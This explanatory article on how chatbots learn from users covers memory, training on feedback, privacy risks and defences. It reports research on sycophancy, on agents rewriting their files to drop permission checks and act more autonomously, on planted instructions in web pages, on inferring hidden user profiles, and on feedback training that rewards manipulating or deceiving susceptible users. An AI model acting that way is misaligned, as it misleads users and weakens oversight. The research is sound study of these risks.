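# Risks of language models that learn from individual users

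## How language models learn from their users

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are chatbots that run on such models. For most of their history, these chatbots began each conversation with no information about the user. Since 2024, the companies have added memory features that carry facts about a user from one chat to the next, and more recently memory that a whole team shares. They also train new versions of their models on users' conversations and ratings, and a few start-ups now sell models that keep training while people use them.

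A model that holds detailed information about a person could adapt to their weaknesses as well as their tastes. It could also pass one user's information to another. One person's input could change the answers everyone else receives, and an assistant that serves several people at once could affect how they treat each other. Which of these risks a product poses depends mostly on where it stores what it learns and who later receives replies that draw on it.

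Developers build such systems so that users get answers suited to their needs and don't have to keep correcting the same mistakes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the announcement of ChatGPT's 2026 memory system, gives the example of an underwater photographer who asks what to buy for automatic flash metering. Without memory, ChatGPT gave a general checklist, and the photographer had to work out which parts were compatible. With memory, it recommended a particular trigger for the camera, housing and flashes that the photographer had mentioned in earlier chats. OpenAI chose the example, but having to explain the same project to a chatbot repeatedly is a familiar problem. Memory cannot fix everything. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes an imaginary coding assistant that knows nothing of software released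 after its training and repeats a mistake that its user has corrected a hundred times. Businesses want models that improve from such corrections, and teams want an assistant that already knows how they work when a new colleague joins.

### Where a typed sentence can go

When a user sends a message, the chatbot's software gives the model a block of text containing the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, any files or notes the software has added, and the new message. The text a model reads when it writes a reply is called the **context**. *What We Risk When AI Systems Remember* (Ireri, 2025) compares it to human working memory, which can hold only a few items at once. Once the chat ends, the context has no lasting effect unless something saves part of it.

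Most products save what a model learns from a user in **stored memory**, which consists of notes or past conversations kept in files or databases outside the model. Software adds some of these to the context of a later chat. **Shared memory** works the same way, except that the system writes it from several users' conversations and reads it when serving any of them.

A model's **weights** are the numbers, usually many billions of them, that determine what text it produces from a given context. Training sets them, and normally every user gets the same ones. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the usual cycle: a developer trains a model, freezes its weights, evaluates it and only then releases it. The weights therefore do not change while people chat. ChatGPT can produce a user's name from an earlier conversation because the name is in its context, without any change to the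 weights.

An operator can find and delete a bad note, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a single lesson from the weights.

A **per-user adapter** is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains for one user and loads only for that user. In a common design, low-rank adaptation, training leaves a large grid of the model's weights, W, unchanged and learns a correction to it. The correction is the product of two much smaller grids, B and A, so the model computes with W + BA instead of W. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, they hold 65,536 numbers together, or about 0.4% as many. A developer can therefore store a separate correction for each customer, whereas storing a separate copy of the whole model for each would cost far too much.

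**Continual learning** means lasting change to a model or its stored memory while the model is in use. Some writers, including the Oxford group, use the term only for changes to the model's weights.

### Whom it can affect

These arrangements differ in where they store the information (in the context, in memory or in the weights) and whom it can affect (one user, a group or everyone).

| Where the information sits | One user | A group | Everyone |
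|---|---|---|---|
| Context | A private chat | A thread in which several people address the assistant | No ordinary route for a user's text |
| Stored memory | Notes for one account | Shared memory for a channel, project or workplace | Possible in principle, but ChatGPT and Claude keep memory by account or by team |
| Weights | A per-user adapter | A model that trains on one organisation's data | The common weights, after training on many users' chats or ratings |

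Suppose Ana tells her employer's chatbot that she is interviewing with a competitor. If she says this in a private chat and it isn't saved, it can affect the chatbot's later replies in that chat but has no effect on anyone else. If she says it in a thread where colleagues also talk to the chatbot, it becomes part of the context for the chatbot's replies to them. Her colleagues could already read it there, but the chatbot may bring it up when one of them asks who could lead a project next spring.

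A note in Ana's stored memory can reappear in any of her later chats, perhaps months after the interview. Other people would learn of it only through what she does with the replies, for instance if she forwards a draft without noticing a line about her plans. If the note is in shared memory, however, the software may include it in the context when her manager asks the assistant to plan next year's staffing. The manager never saw Ana's message and does not have to ask about her by name for this to happen.

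Training a per-user adapter on the sentence changes only the replies that Ana gets, provided that the service loads the adapter only for her. If her employer has a model that trains on the whole company's conversations, the sentence also affects the weights used to answer her colleagues. If it is used to train the weights that all users share, it could affect the replies to anyone, including the competitor's recruiters. But one sentence among millions normally changes those shared weights very little, and it tends to have less effect there than in an adapter or a company model. The most likely result is a tiny shift in how the model answers people who talk about job interviews. The model is less likely to reproduce what Ana wrote, but that would harm her more.

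The same sentence can be in several of these places at once. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a saved memory that came from it, and the company may train on both chats and remembered information from personal accounts if the user's settings allow it. If someone in Ana's position deletes the conversation, the note may remain, and the company may already have trained on both.

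### The steps of each kind of learning

**Writing and retrieving memories.** First, a model goes through a conversation and notes what seems worth keeping. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2023) built an early research version, in which the assistant generates records from a dialogue and stores them in a memory bank for use in later replies. Next, the system files the notes under an account, a project or a channel, which determines who can be affected later. When a new message arrives, the software can add all the notes to the context if there are few. If there are many, a common method turns each note and the new message into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then picks the notes whose numbers are closest to those of the message. Finally, the model writes its reply with the selected notes in its context.

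Each step can go wrong on its own. The model may record a joke as a fact, the system may store a note where it will be used in the wrong people's chats, or the search may retrieve something true that does not belong in the conversation.

**Periodic training on conversations.** The developer collects chats from users whose settings permit it, filters them and trains a new version of the model. In the simplest form of training, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each fragment, given everything before it. The training program measures the error as

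loss = −Σ log p(next fragment | all earlier fragments)

and then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces this loss:

new weights = old weights − step size × gradient of the loss

The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased, and each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. After very many steps, the model is more likely to produce text like the text in the conversations. A developer can train on whole conversations or only on the model's replies, and companies publish little about which they do. The choice matters to a user because training on whole conversations teaches the model to predict the user's own words, while training on replies does so only where a reply repeats them. The developer then tests the new version and releases it to everyone.

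**Training on ratings.** User feedback is any rating or behaviour that training treats as a score for the chatbot's replies, such as a thumbs-up or a programmer's decision to accept a suggested line of code. Developers usually start by training a second model, the reward model, to predict what score people would give a reply in a given conversation. The chatbot then writes many replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more likely. If Ana gives a thumbs-up to a sympathetic answer about her job search, training on her rating may make the chatbot more sympathetic to other users, even in conversations unrelated to job searches.

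**Frequent updates from live use.** With these methods, a developer can collect users' reactions, update the weights and release the new version within hours rather than months, as the company behind the code editor Cursor has done with its own models. The weights of the Oxford group's hypothetical coding assistant change continually, as users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Such a model also drifts away from the version its developer last tested.

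**Training an adapter for each user.** The program computes the gradient from one person's conversations or ratings and uses it to update only that person's adapter matrices, B and A, while the shared weights stay frozen. When the person sends a message, the service loads their adapter alongside the shared model and unloads it afterwards. The method doesn't guarantee that this separation will last. If the developer later averages many people's adapters into the shared weights, what each person taught the model can affect everyone.

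### What the large companies offer

Memory of individual users is now standard in chatbots. OpenAI says the first version of ChatGPT's memory came in April 2024 (Ireri puts the launch in February) and relied on strong cues, such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore. In April 2025 the company added a background process that draws on past chats and writes memories without being asked. A new version of this process began to roll out in the United States on 4 June 2026, a date confirmed by the technology news site Thurrott. The new version also revises old entries, so a note about an upcoming trip becomes a note about a past one. ChatGPT can now also draw on saved files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Ireri dates the arrival of memory to February 2025 in Google's Gemini, April 2025 in xAI's chatbot and August 2025 in Claude.

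Users often get memory features without asking for them. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for individual plans, and Claude saves notes during conversations. It leaves out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user turns on a separate setting. Anthropic does not list job searches among those subjects, and it says Claude does remember a user's role and the people in their work and life.

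Training has its own settings, which differ from company to company:

- **OpenAI** may train on chats from personal accounts unless the user opts out, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*.
- **Anthropic** makes users choose. Anthropic told existing users in 2025 that after 8 October they would have to select a training setting to go on using Claude. If they allow training, the company keeps the data for five years.
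- **Google** ties training to the setting that saves a user's Gemini history. In the privacy notice that Google (2025) published in March of that year, the setting was on by default for adults. A later notice from Google (2026) adds that the setting does not stop the company from turning chats into anonymised data to improve its services.

Opting out of training does not always cover conversations on which a user gives feedback. If a ChatGPT user has turned training off but rates a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation. Google makes a similar exception for users who send feedback, according to a copy of its notice kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes thumbs feedback separately from the training setting. When a user gives this feedback, the company stores the whole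 related conversation for up to five years, removes the link to the user's identity and may train on it. A person who rates a well-formatted table may not realise that they are also sharing everything they typed in the same chat.

Business accounts have stronger protection because OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on their data by default. A remark to an office assistant might be saved in its memory but would not normally be used for training. Feedback is again an exception. According to the version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* for commercial customers, Anthropic may train on a chat if the user presses the thumbs button.

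Some workplace assistants now have memory that users share. OpenAI's *More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT* (2025) announced shared projects, in which ChatGPT remembers details from all members and uses them in new conversations within the project. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) announced an assistant for Slack, the workplace messaging service. Each channel has one Claude, shared by everyone in it, which collects information about the team's work as it follows the conversation. Fortune (2026) contrasted it with Slack's own Slackbot, which serves each person privately.

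According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Tag, which is in public beta, keeps its notes by channel rather than by person. Anyone in a channel can read and change that channel's notes. From a public channel, Claude can also save notes for the whole workspace, which it reads in every other channel, including private ones. Notes from one-to-one messages stay separate, so if Ana mentions her interview in a direct message, the notes from it should stay with that conversation. If she mentions it in a public channel, Claude could in principle save a note and use it in channels she has never joined, although Anthropic intends workspace notes for things like company-wide conventions. At the launch in June, the company said that administrators could set up separate identities, so that an assistant for the sales team would not pass its memories to one for engineers. Where Claude can use a note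 therefore depends partly on choices that Ana cannot see.

### Start-ups that sell continual learning

As the companies describe them, none of these products changes a model's weights during a conversation. In January 2026 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative judged that continual learning at scale had not yet reached the most advanced models and probably would not soon. Smaller companies already sell versions of continual learning.

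The company Engram claims that each person's model updates about every minute. If so, a user's remark could change their model's weights, and therefore its replies to them, within five minutes. However, fast updates are not necessarily useful.

Trajectory sells the same idea to organisations. According to Inc. Russia, a customer takes an open model (one whose weights anybody can download), connects it to its staff's applications and collects data on how well the model performs. The platform then automatically retrains the model on that data. The company has 18 employees and raised $45 million at a valuation of $300 million, in a round led by the venture fund Sequoia. Its customers include Harvey and Rogo, which use it to train models in contract analysis and company valuation, and Nvidia, which is also an investor. The founders say that people stay in control of the training, which makes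 their approach much safer than unsupervised self-improvement. The funding and customer list are evidence of demand, but not of how much the retrained models improve or what else they learn from the staff whose work they are trained on.

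## What a model stores about a person and how that changes its answers

Stored memory can harm a user even if no one else sees it, because the notes may be wrong or make the replies worse. A note can record what a user said, what the system inferred, or something that isn't true of the user. If Ana writes that she is interviewing with a competitor, a note of the interview records her statement. A note that she dislikes her manager would be an inference, which might be correct. If she asks which inhaler suits a child with asthma and the system notes that Ana has asthma, it has attributed her son's illness to her. The system can make the same kind of error if her husband looks up divorce lawyers on her account. An accurate note that she is job-hunting becomes false once she stops.

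### Two thousand ChatGPT memories

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined what ChatGPT had saved about real users. The researchers recruited 80 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each had used ChatGPT for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations with it. The participants requested copies of their data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and donated them to the study. The researchers then looked for each time ChatGPT had used its memory tool and found 2,050 entries, from 65 of the 80 participants.

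Only 84 of these entries, or 4%, followed a message with words such as "remember", "save" or "forget". ChatGPT wrote the other 96% without a detected request. The true share of unrequested entries may be somewhat lower, because the trigger words the paper lists are all English and 30 of the 65 users wrote mainly in other languages.

The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the entries. It labeled 28% as containing personal data, such as names or economic circumstances, and 7% as containing data in the GDPR's special categories, which include health, religion and sexual orientation. Health was by far the most common of these categories. At the time, OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT would not save sensitive information unless the user asked. Dash and colleagues count 151 special-category entries, so even if all 84 requests concerned sensitive data, ChatGPT would have saved 67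 such entries unasked. GPT-4o's labels are rough, however, and on a sample of 100 entries its labels matched the researchers' 74% of the time.

GPT-4o also found psychological content in 52% of entries. About three-quarters of those entries recorded a desire, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so the content was usually less intimate than it sounds. Only 14% recorded an emotion. Some entries were still very revealing. One described a user who felt lonely despite having friends and family, and another described someone who relied on ChatGPT's advice because they had little money and limited access to their doctors.

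According to the paper's abstract, 84% of the memories are directly grounded in what users wrote. That figure is the average share of words in a memory that also appeared somewhere in the user's history, including earlier memories. The share was 47% when the researchers compared each memory only with the message that triggered it. Matching words is a weak test, since a memory can reuse a person's words and still get their meaning wrong.

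GPT-4o rated how well the conversation history supported each entry ChatGPT had saved. It judged that users had stated 77% of the entries in the same or similar words, 14% were logical inferences, 5% had weak support and 4% had none. For example, one user asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy, and ChatGPT noted that he wanted to improve his energy levels through his diet, which is a reasonable inference. Another asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved "User likes Nirvana", although the person could have been choosing music for somebody else.

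About 185 entries had weak or no support, nearly three for each person who had memories. Some of them were probably accurate, because GPT-4o could not see files that users had uploaded. The study compared notes with messages rather than with the donors' lives, so it gives no rate for mistakes about whom a message concerned. If Ana's husband asked about divorce lawyers on her account, for example, a note that she was considering divorce would match the chat history even if it was wrong.

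*The Personalization Mirage* (2026) describes deployed memory systems as biased towards keeping old entries. The instructions in its own pilot test reproduced this bias by telling models to keep an entry unless a new message directly contradicted it. A user who gives up looking for a job may never send such a message.

The donors were a small group of regular users, mostly men and almost all from the United States and Europe. The study covers notes that ChatGPT wrote during conversations, not what OpenAI's background process compiles from past chats. It was also published before the June 2026 version of ChatGPT's memory, which revises old entries. That version may leave fewer outdated facts, but each revision gives the model another chance to add its own inferences.

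### How stored facts alter a reply

Once the software adds notes to the context, they can influence any part of the reply, even when they are irrelevant to the question. For example, the model may bring up Ana's interview when she asks how compound interest works. It may offer her fewer options because it assumes that people like her would not want the rest. It may also become more sycophantic, which means agreeing with or flattering her even when this makes its answer less accurate or harms her interests.

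Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured all of these effects in 13 models. They tested each model with no information about the user, with a profile of ten attributes such as age, health and preferences, with past conversations, and with both the profile and the conversations. The paper reports average "degradation" of 45.9%, 41.7% and 61.7%. These figures are falls in percentage points on three different scores, from the condition with no user information to the one with both kinds, and are easy to mistake for losses of accuracy. The table gives averages across the 13 models.

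| Score from 0 to 100 (higher is better) | No user information | Profile | Past chats | Both | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding irrelevant personal details, as rated by another model | 100 | 51 | 95 | 54 | 45.9 |
| Share of the options useful to this user that the reply included | 81 | 43 | 55 | 40 | 41.7 |
| Not drifting towards the user's preferences, as rated by another model | 87 | 31 | 67 | 25 | 61.7 |

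Accuracy fell far less. Adding a profile reduced the share of correct answers by at most 4.3% when three of the models answered standard questions in mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

Models differed greatly in how often they brought up irrelevant details. When given both kinds of information, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini scored 96.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 15.6. Past chats alone did little harm on this measure, perhaps because the software first checked whether a question called for them and may often have left them out.

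To measure how much the models narrowed people's options, the researchers combined 50 imaginary people with 100 requests for advice. They pooled the models' suggestions for each request and marked which ones would be useful to each person. A short reply scores badly on this measure even if it contains the best suggestions, and many users would prefer it to a long list. More worryingly, the chance that a reply left out a useful option varied with the person's gender, age and physical health, and users have no way of knowing that others were shown options they weren't.

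The sycophancy score has a similar weakness, because a reply that suits a user's preferences may be what they want. Wang and colleagues also ran a clearer test with posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose cases in which the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with the poster 67.5% of the time without a profile and more than 80% of the time with one.

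The profile's content determined which way the replies leaned. When the researchers reversed a preference in the profile, 94.8% of the replies moved to the opposite side. But whether the replies leaned at all did not usually depend on the kind of person described. The researchers retested 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic replies under 20 other conditions. The sycophancy was a general tendency in 57.8% of cases and specific to certain profiles in only 5.5%.

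*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect with two weeks of real context from 38 users. Memory profiles were associated with the largest increases in agreement, including 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models' mirroring of users' viewpoints increased only when the models could accurately infer those viewpoints from the context. However, some models also agreed more after reading synthetic conversations that came from no user, so part of the effect may come from having any conversation in the context rather than from knowing about the person.

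### Profiles that reinforce themselves

A reply that draws on memory also affects what the user says next, and therefore what the system stores. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin, 2026) describes a simulation in which a user mentioned changing shifts and the system saved the remark. In a later session, the assistant assumed the user worked shifts. The user confirmed this and added a detail, which the system also saved.

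An assistant's guess about a user can be stored as fact even if the user never confirms it. People who want help with one problem often ignore a mistaken aside about something else. In the simulations, the model writing the notes had instructions to record only what the user said, but the notes still included claims that the assistant had introduced and the user had not corrected.

Kaneko and colleagues created 300 simulated users, each with 24 attributes taken from one respondent to a US census survey. Claude Sonnet 5 played the users, and four other models served as their assistant over 80 sessions. The system kept notes in both conditions, but the assistant could read them in only one. The researchers had a model guess the attributes from the notes. In the later sessions, the model guessed more attributes correctly when the assistant had been reading the notes, and the gap generally widened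 with time.

The assistant's replies seem to have caused most of this difference. In the first message of a session, users revealed their attributes at nearly the same rate with and without memory. In later messages, they stated or confirmed an attribute 18.5% of the time with memory and 12.1% without it. When the researchers removed the assistant's mentions of what it had stored, new disclosures over ten sessions fell from 58 to 37 per 1,000 attributes, about twice the fall they would have expected from the effect on the next message alone. This is good evidence, at least among simulated users, that mentioning stored information leads users to disclose more, which gives the assistant more to mention.

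The evidence from people is much more limited. In a pilot with eight participants, the notes revealed more new attributes about each person when memory was on, even though the researchers had told participants not to state any.

Most of what the assistants carried forward in the simulations was correct, so their profiles of users mainly became more detailed rather than false. But Kaneko and colleagues report that errors became entrenched when users left them uncorrected. Users had no good alternative, because correcting an error means revealing the truth, and refusing to discuss a subject can also be informative. Simulated users without health insurance declined to talk about it more often than those who had it, and after a refusal the model's next guess shifted towards "not covered".

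### When routine chats change an agent's habits

Personal agents are assistants that can act for their users, so their notes can change what they do as well as what they write. OpenClaw, for example, keeps memories and standing instructions in files that it rereads in later sessions. If Ana is busy one afternoon and tells such an agent to send one message without checking with her first, it might save this as a rule for all her messages.

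Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Chats Turn Toxic*, tested whether ordinary conversations produce rules like that. They call the problem "unintended long-term state poisoning", although poisoning usually means a deliberate attack and nobody attacks the agent here. GPT-5.4 wrote 70 routine conversations in English and Chinese, and OpenClaw went through them with each of four models. The researchers then checked what had changed in its files. They gave each file a severity from 0 to 3 for weaker requirements to ask permission, wider use of tools and more unsupervised action. The score for a file was

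file score = weight × (permission + tools + autonomy) / 3

The weight was 3 for core files such as long-term memory and 1 or 2 for less important ones, so a single core file could add at most 9 points. The harm score was the sum over all changed files.

Routine conversations produced average harm scores between 3.9 and 6.7, depending on the model. Other versions of the conversations contained a planted malicious instruction, for example in a web page or a tool's output. For GPT-5.4, the worst of these versions scored 5.96, compared with 5.47 for the routine conversations. By this measure, a user's casual remarks can loosen an agent's rules almost as much as an attack does.

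The score covers what the agent wrote in its files, not any harm it went on to do, and it tends to flag changes that people consider minor. The researchers also designed the conversations around risky patterns, such as requests for confirmation gradually disappearing, so the conversations are not a fair sample of daily use. When the researchers built 50 conversations from real chats instead, the scores were lower but still above zero for every model.

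### Working out a hidden profile from outside

Even if the notes are kept private, an agent's behavior may reveal what they contain. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people or businesses that deal with an agent acting for a user can reconstruct the user's profile from the agent's choices.

The program UMPeek sends an agent ordinary requests and checks what the agent chooses when a request leaves details open. It might ask for a restaurant without mentioning diet. If the agent recommends vegetarian places, UMPeek repeats the request to check whether this was a coincidence. It then gives the agent a different task, such as arranging catering. If the agent chooses vegetarian food again, UMPeek infers that the hidden profile probably contains a vegetarian diet. If the agent chooses a menu full of meat,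 UMPeek discards that inference.

Li and colleagues scored the results with F1, which combines the share of the program's claims that were right with the share of the hidden information it found. A perfect score is 1. Across almost 49,000 tests with up to 16 follow-up requests, UMPeek scored 0.619, and the best earlier method scored 0.100. On a smaller set of tests, UMPeek scored 0.651 when each request depended on the previous answers. With about as many requests in a fixed order, it scored 0.281, and the first reply alone revealed almost nothing.

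UMPeek also worked on commercial memory services from Google, Amazon and Mem0. With at most three requests, its average score was 0.500, compared with 0.180 for the best alternative. In one case it asked for lesser-known places in Iceland, received suggestions that suited photographers and correctly inferred an interest in travel photography. This part of the study tested only 20 facts per service. The user histories were synthetic, and the researchers had already confirmed that the services retained each fact, so the score does not estimate how much of a real person's profile an outsider could recover.

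The attack works only on an agent that uses its owner's profile when answering outsiders. Strangers cannot question a private chatbot account, but a supplier could question an agent that handles a company's orders.

### Remedies and what users lose

Developers can try to stop a system from saving sensitive or harmful notes. Dash and colleagues trained models to reword users' questions before they reach the chatbot, so that "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a general question about strategies for quitting. They tested this on about 36 questions and judged that around nine in ten rewordings got an equally useful answer. Protecting privacy may reduce usefulness more over many sessions. In simulations by Kaneko and colleagues, anonymising what users said or what the system stored removed much of the improvement that memory brings.

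For agents, Xu and colleagues built a check that runs after each conversation. Other models read the changes to the agent's files and undo any that look dangerous. The strictest version cut the harm scores to 0.14 or less and cost under half a cent per conversation, but it also undid between 49% and 61% of the harmless changes. They suggest asking the user to confirm doubtful changes instead, which would keep more of the harmless changes but bring back some of the interruptions that a personal agent is meant to avoid.

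Another approach is to change how the software presents memories to the model. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, sorted memories under headings such as health, finance and employment instead of in a single list. They tested seven models on questions designed to provoke mistakes, including questions where a memory from one part of life could wrongly affect advice about another. That error occurred in 56.2% of cases with the single list. Headings that a model could adapt to each user reduced the rate by 8.8 percentage points on average, and the models used relevant memories slightly better. Sycophancy hardly changed, falling from 96.5% to about 95%.

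A stricter filter, which showed the models only the notes most similar to the question, cut the wrong use of memories to 24.4%, but the models then failed to use helpful memories 71.3% of the time, up from 23.3%. *OP-Bench* (2026) found the same difficulty across 40 combinations of models, memory systems and corrective methods, none of which greatly reduced excessive personalisation without making useful personalisation worse.

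Developers can also instruct the model on how to reply. Wang and colleagues had models consider, before answering, whether the user's information was necessary. Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 15.6 to 91.0. The other problems were harder to fix, and it is evidently easier to keep a model from mentioning a fact than to keep the fact from influencing its answer. With this step, GPT-5.4-mini included 45.4% of the useful options, up from 39.1%, but it had included 86.5% when it had no user information.

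Kaneko and colleagues got the most promising result by telling assistants not to state personal attributes or take them for granted. The notes then revealed about as much as when the assistant couldn't read them, and the replies kept most of the benefit of memory. This instruction may not stop an outsider like the one Li and colleagues imagined, who needs only the agent's choices. Li and colleagues' strongest defence withheld choices that would have been different without the profile. It reduced UMPeek's average score to 0.187 but made the agents worse at personalised tasks.

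A user can avoid many of these problems by turning memory off, but the replies get worse. In all four assistants that Kaneko and colleagues tested, memory made replies more helpful and especially more consistent with what the user had said in earlier sessions. Without memory, the assistants asked more open questions and relied on unfounded assumptions about the user in 10.9% of replies, compared with 7.1% with it. Turning memory off also does not remove what a company already holds. In the simulations without memory, the system still kept notes on every session, and a model could infer many of the users' attributes from those notes.

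## What counts as manipulating a user and why training might reward it

A chatbot that remembers Ana's job search can use it to give her better advice or to push her towards a decision. Researchers disagree about when pushing becomes manipulation. The disagreement matters in practice because some definitions imply that a model without intentions cannot manipulate anyone, however it affects people.

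### Four elements of a definition

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, reviewed earlier definitions and found that they draw on four elements.

- **Incentive.** A system has an incentive to do something if doing it would increase its reward in training. A system may never act on an incentive, for instance because it had too little data. And a model with random weights could, with a tiny probability, write a very manipulative message without any incentive.
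- **Intent.** A system has intent if people can understand it as planning how its behaviour will affect some objective. This separates a consistent pattern from an accident, such as a bad reply that a model tries once during training. It is hard to measure, because nobody can reliably read from a model's weights what it expects its actions to lead to.
- **Covertness.** This is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
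- **Harm.** A common test asks whether the person would have been better off without the action. To apply it, somebody has to decide which changes are bad and guess what the person would have done otherwise.

Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. If Ana knows that someone is influencing her, they are persuading her if she agrees to it and coercing her if she doesn't. But it is unclear what she has to be unaware of for the influence to be covert. Hardly anyone understands how a chatbot arrives at its words, so on a loose reading almost everything it writes is covert.

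Later work combines these elements differently. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats it as harmful persuasion that deliberately bypasses a person's capacity to reason. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) requires an intention to change someone's decision, an incentive to do so and the ability to deny it. Cheong, in *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy*, proposes a definition that does not depend on intention.

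### Manipulation as causing a mistake

Definitions that require manipulation to be hidden don't easily cover pressure that everybody can see. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. A parent whose teenager keeps asking for a new phone can see what the teenager is doing, but many people would still call it manipulation.

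The philosopher Robert Noggle's account covers both hidden tricks and open pressure. He thinks manipulation works by getting a person to make a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, too much attention to something unimportant or an emotion that doesn't fit the situation. It may also be a choice that goes against the person's better judgement, as when a tired parent buys the phone while still thinking it is a bad idea.

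A true statement can be manipulative. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tries to keep a person off a flight by telling them about recent plane crashes. The crashes happened, but hearing about them makes a very small risk seem important.

Noggle's account has its own difficulties. It needs a standard for which emotions and how much attention are appropriate, and people disagree about that. Also, not everyone who gives in to pressure is probably acting against their better judgement, since a parent might reasonably decide that giving a child a phone is worth it for some quiet.

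### Three hard cases

**A tutor hides a pupil's poor chances.** A tutoring program correctly predicts that a pupil will probably fail an exam in June, but it tells her only about the topics in which she has improved, and she keeps studying. The influence is covert, and it works because she overestimates her chances, so it is manipulation under both Noggle's account and a covertness test. It is much less clear whether it harms her. She learns more than she would have if she had given up, but she might have preferred to take a different exam. If the definition of manipulation required harm, we couldn't classify the case until we knew how her year turned out. It is simpler to say that the tutor manipulated her and then ask whether the benefit excuses it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which a teacher manipulates a student into taking a class that later gives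 her more options.

**A companion discourages goodbyes.** A user of a companion app types that he is going to bed, and the program replies that it will be lonely without him. He can see that the reply is meant to make him stay. If manipulation must be covert, and covert means that he is unaware of the attempt, this is not manipulation. If covert means that he is unaware of the reason for the attempt, it might be, because he probably doesn't know whether the company's training rewarded long conversations. Noggle's account more clearly counts the reply as manipulation if the program cannot be lonely, because the user's guilt then doesn't fit the situation. Even if he knows this, he may stay up against his better judgement. Losing a quarter of an hour once does him little harm, but losing it every night could do a lot.

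**A coach uses a client's vanity.** A fitness program has a note that its user cares a lot about his looks. When he skips a session, it mentions how he will look in the photographs at his sister's wedding, and he goes for a run. The definitions disagree most about this case. The philosopher Joel Rudinow counted playing on a person's supposed weakness as manipulation, and vanity is a natural example. Under Noggle's account, this depends on what the program wrote. If exercise will improve the user's appearance and he cares about that, the program has given him a true reason to run. If it exaggerates the effect or makes him ashamed of a normal body, it has caused a mistake. Consent also matters, because a user who has asked the coach to appeal to his vanity knows about the influence and has agreed to it.

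These cases support defining manipulation by chatbots fairly broadly, as influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. This definition includes the tutor and the companion, while whether it includes the coach depends on what he says and what the user has agreed to. It requires neither harm nor intent, so people can assess a reply without first establishing what the model intended or what happened to the user afterwards.

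### Persuasion, personalisation and sycophancy

Suppose the competitor offers Ana a job and she asks a chatbot whether to take it. If the chatbot argues that the new job pays more and has better prospects, it is trying to **persuade** her, and she can check the reasons and reject them. If it remembers that she has a son with asthma and compares the two employers' health insurance, it is **personalising** its answer. Personalisation affects what information goes into a reply, and the reply can still be entirely honest.

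If the chatbot praises Ana's decision because she seems to be leaning towards the offer, it is being **sycophantic**. It tells her what she wants to hear, perhaps without changing her opinion. If it exploits her worry about letting people down by exaggerating how badly her colleagues would cope without her, it is **manipulating** her. This reply is also personalised, but it isn't sycophantic, because it pushes her away from what she wanted.

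Sycophancy and manipulation can overlap. *CogManip* (2026), a test of manipulative behaviour in language models, counts gaining a user's trust through "excessive catering" as a manipulation strategy. Flattery can make a person less critical of the next suggestion. It can also earn a good rating by itself, in which case the reply has influenced the rater's judgement of it.

### The argument from training

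A developer could build a manipulative chatbot on purpose, for example to sell something. The argument about training concerns developers who want nothing of the kind:

1. Training on user feedback makes a model more likely to write replies that users score highly.
2. A reply can earn a higher score by changing a user's mood, beliefs or wishes as well as by serving the wishes they already have.
3. Training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not the developer intended it.
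4. Conversations and stored notes contain cues about which users are susceptible.
5. Training on user feedback therefore favours manipulating susceptible users and treating everyone else well.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) calls users "gameable" if a model can use harmful means to get good feedback from them. An example with invented numbers shows why a small group of gameable users could matter. Suppose 2% of users are gameable. Honest replies earn an average approval of 0.70 from all users. Manipulative replies earn 0.95 from gameable users and 0.20 from the rest, who notice the manipulation and dislike it.

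| What the model does | Calculation | Average approval |
|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.70 | 0.700 |
| Manipulates everyone | 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.20 | 0.215 |
| Manipulates only the gameable 2% | 0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.70 | 0.705 |

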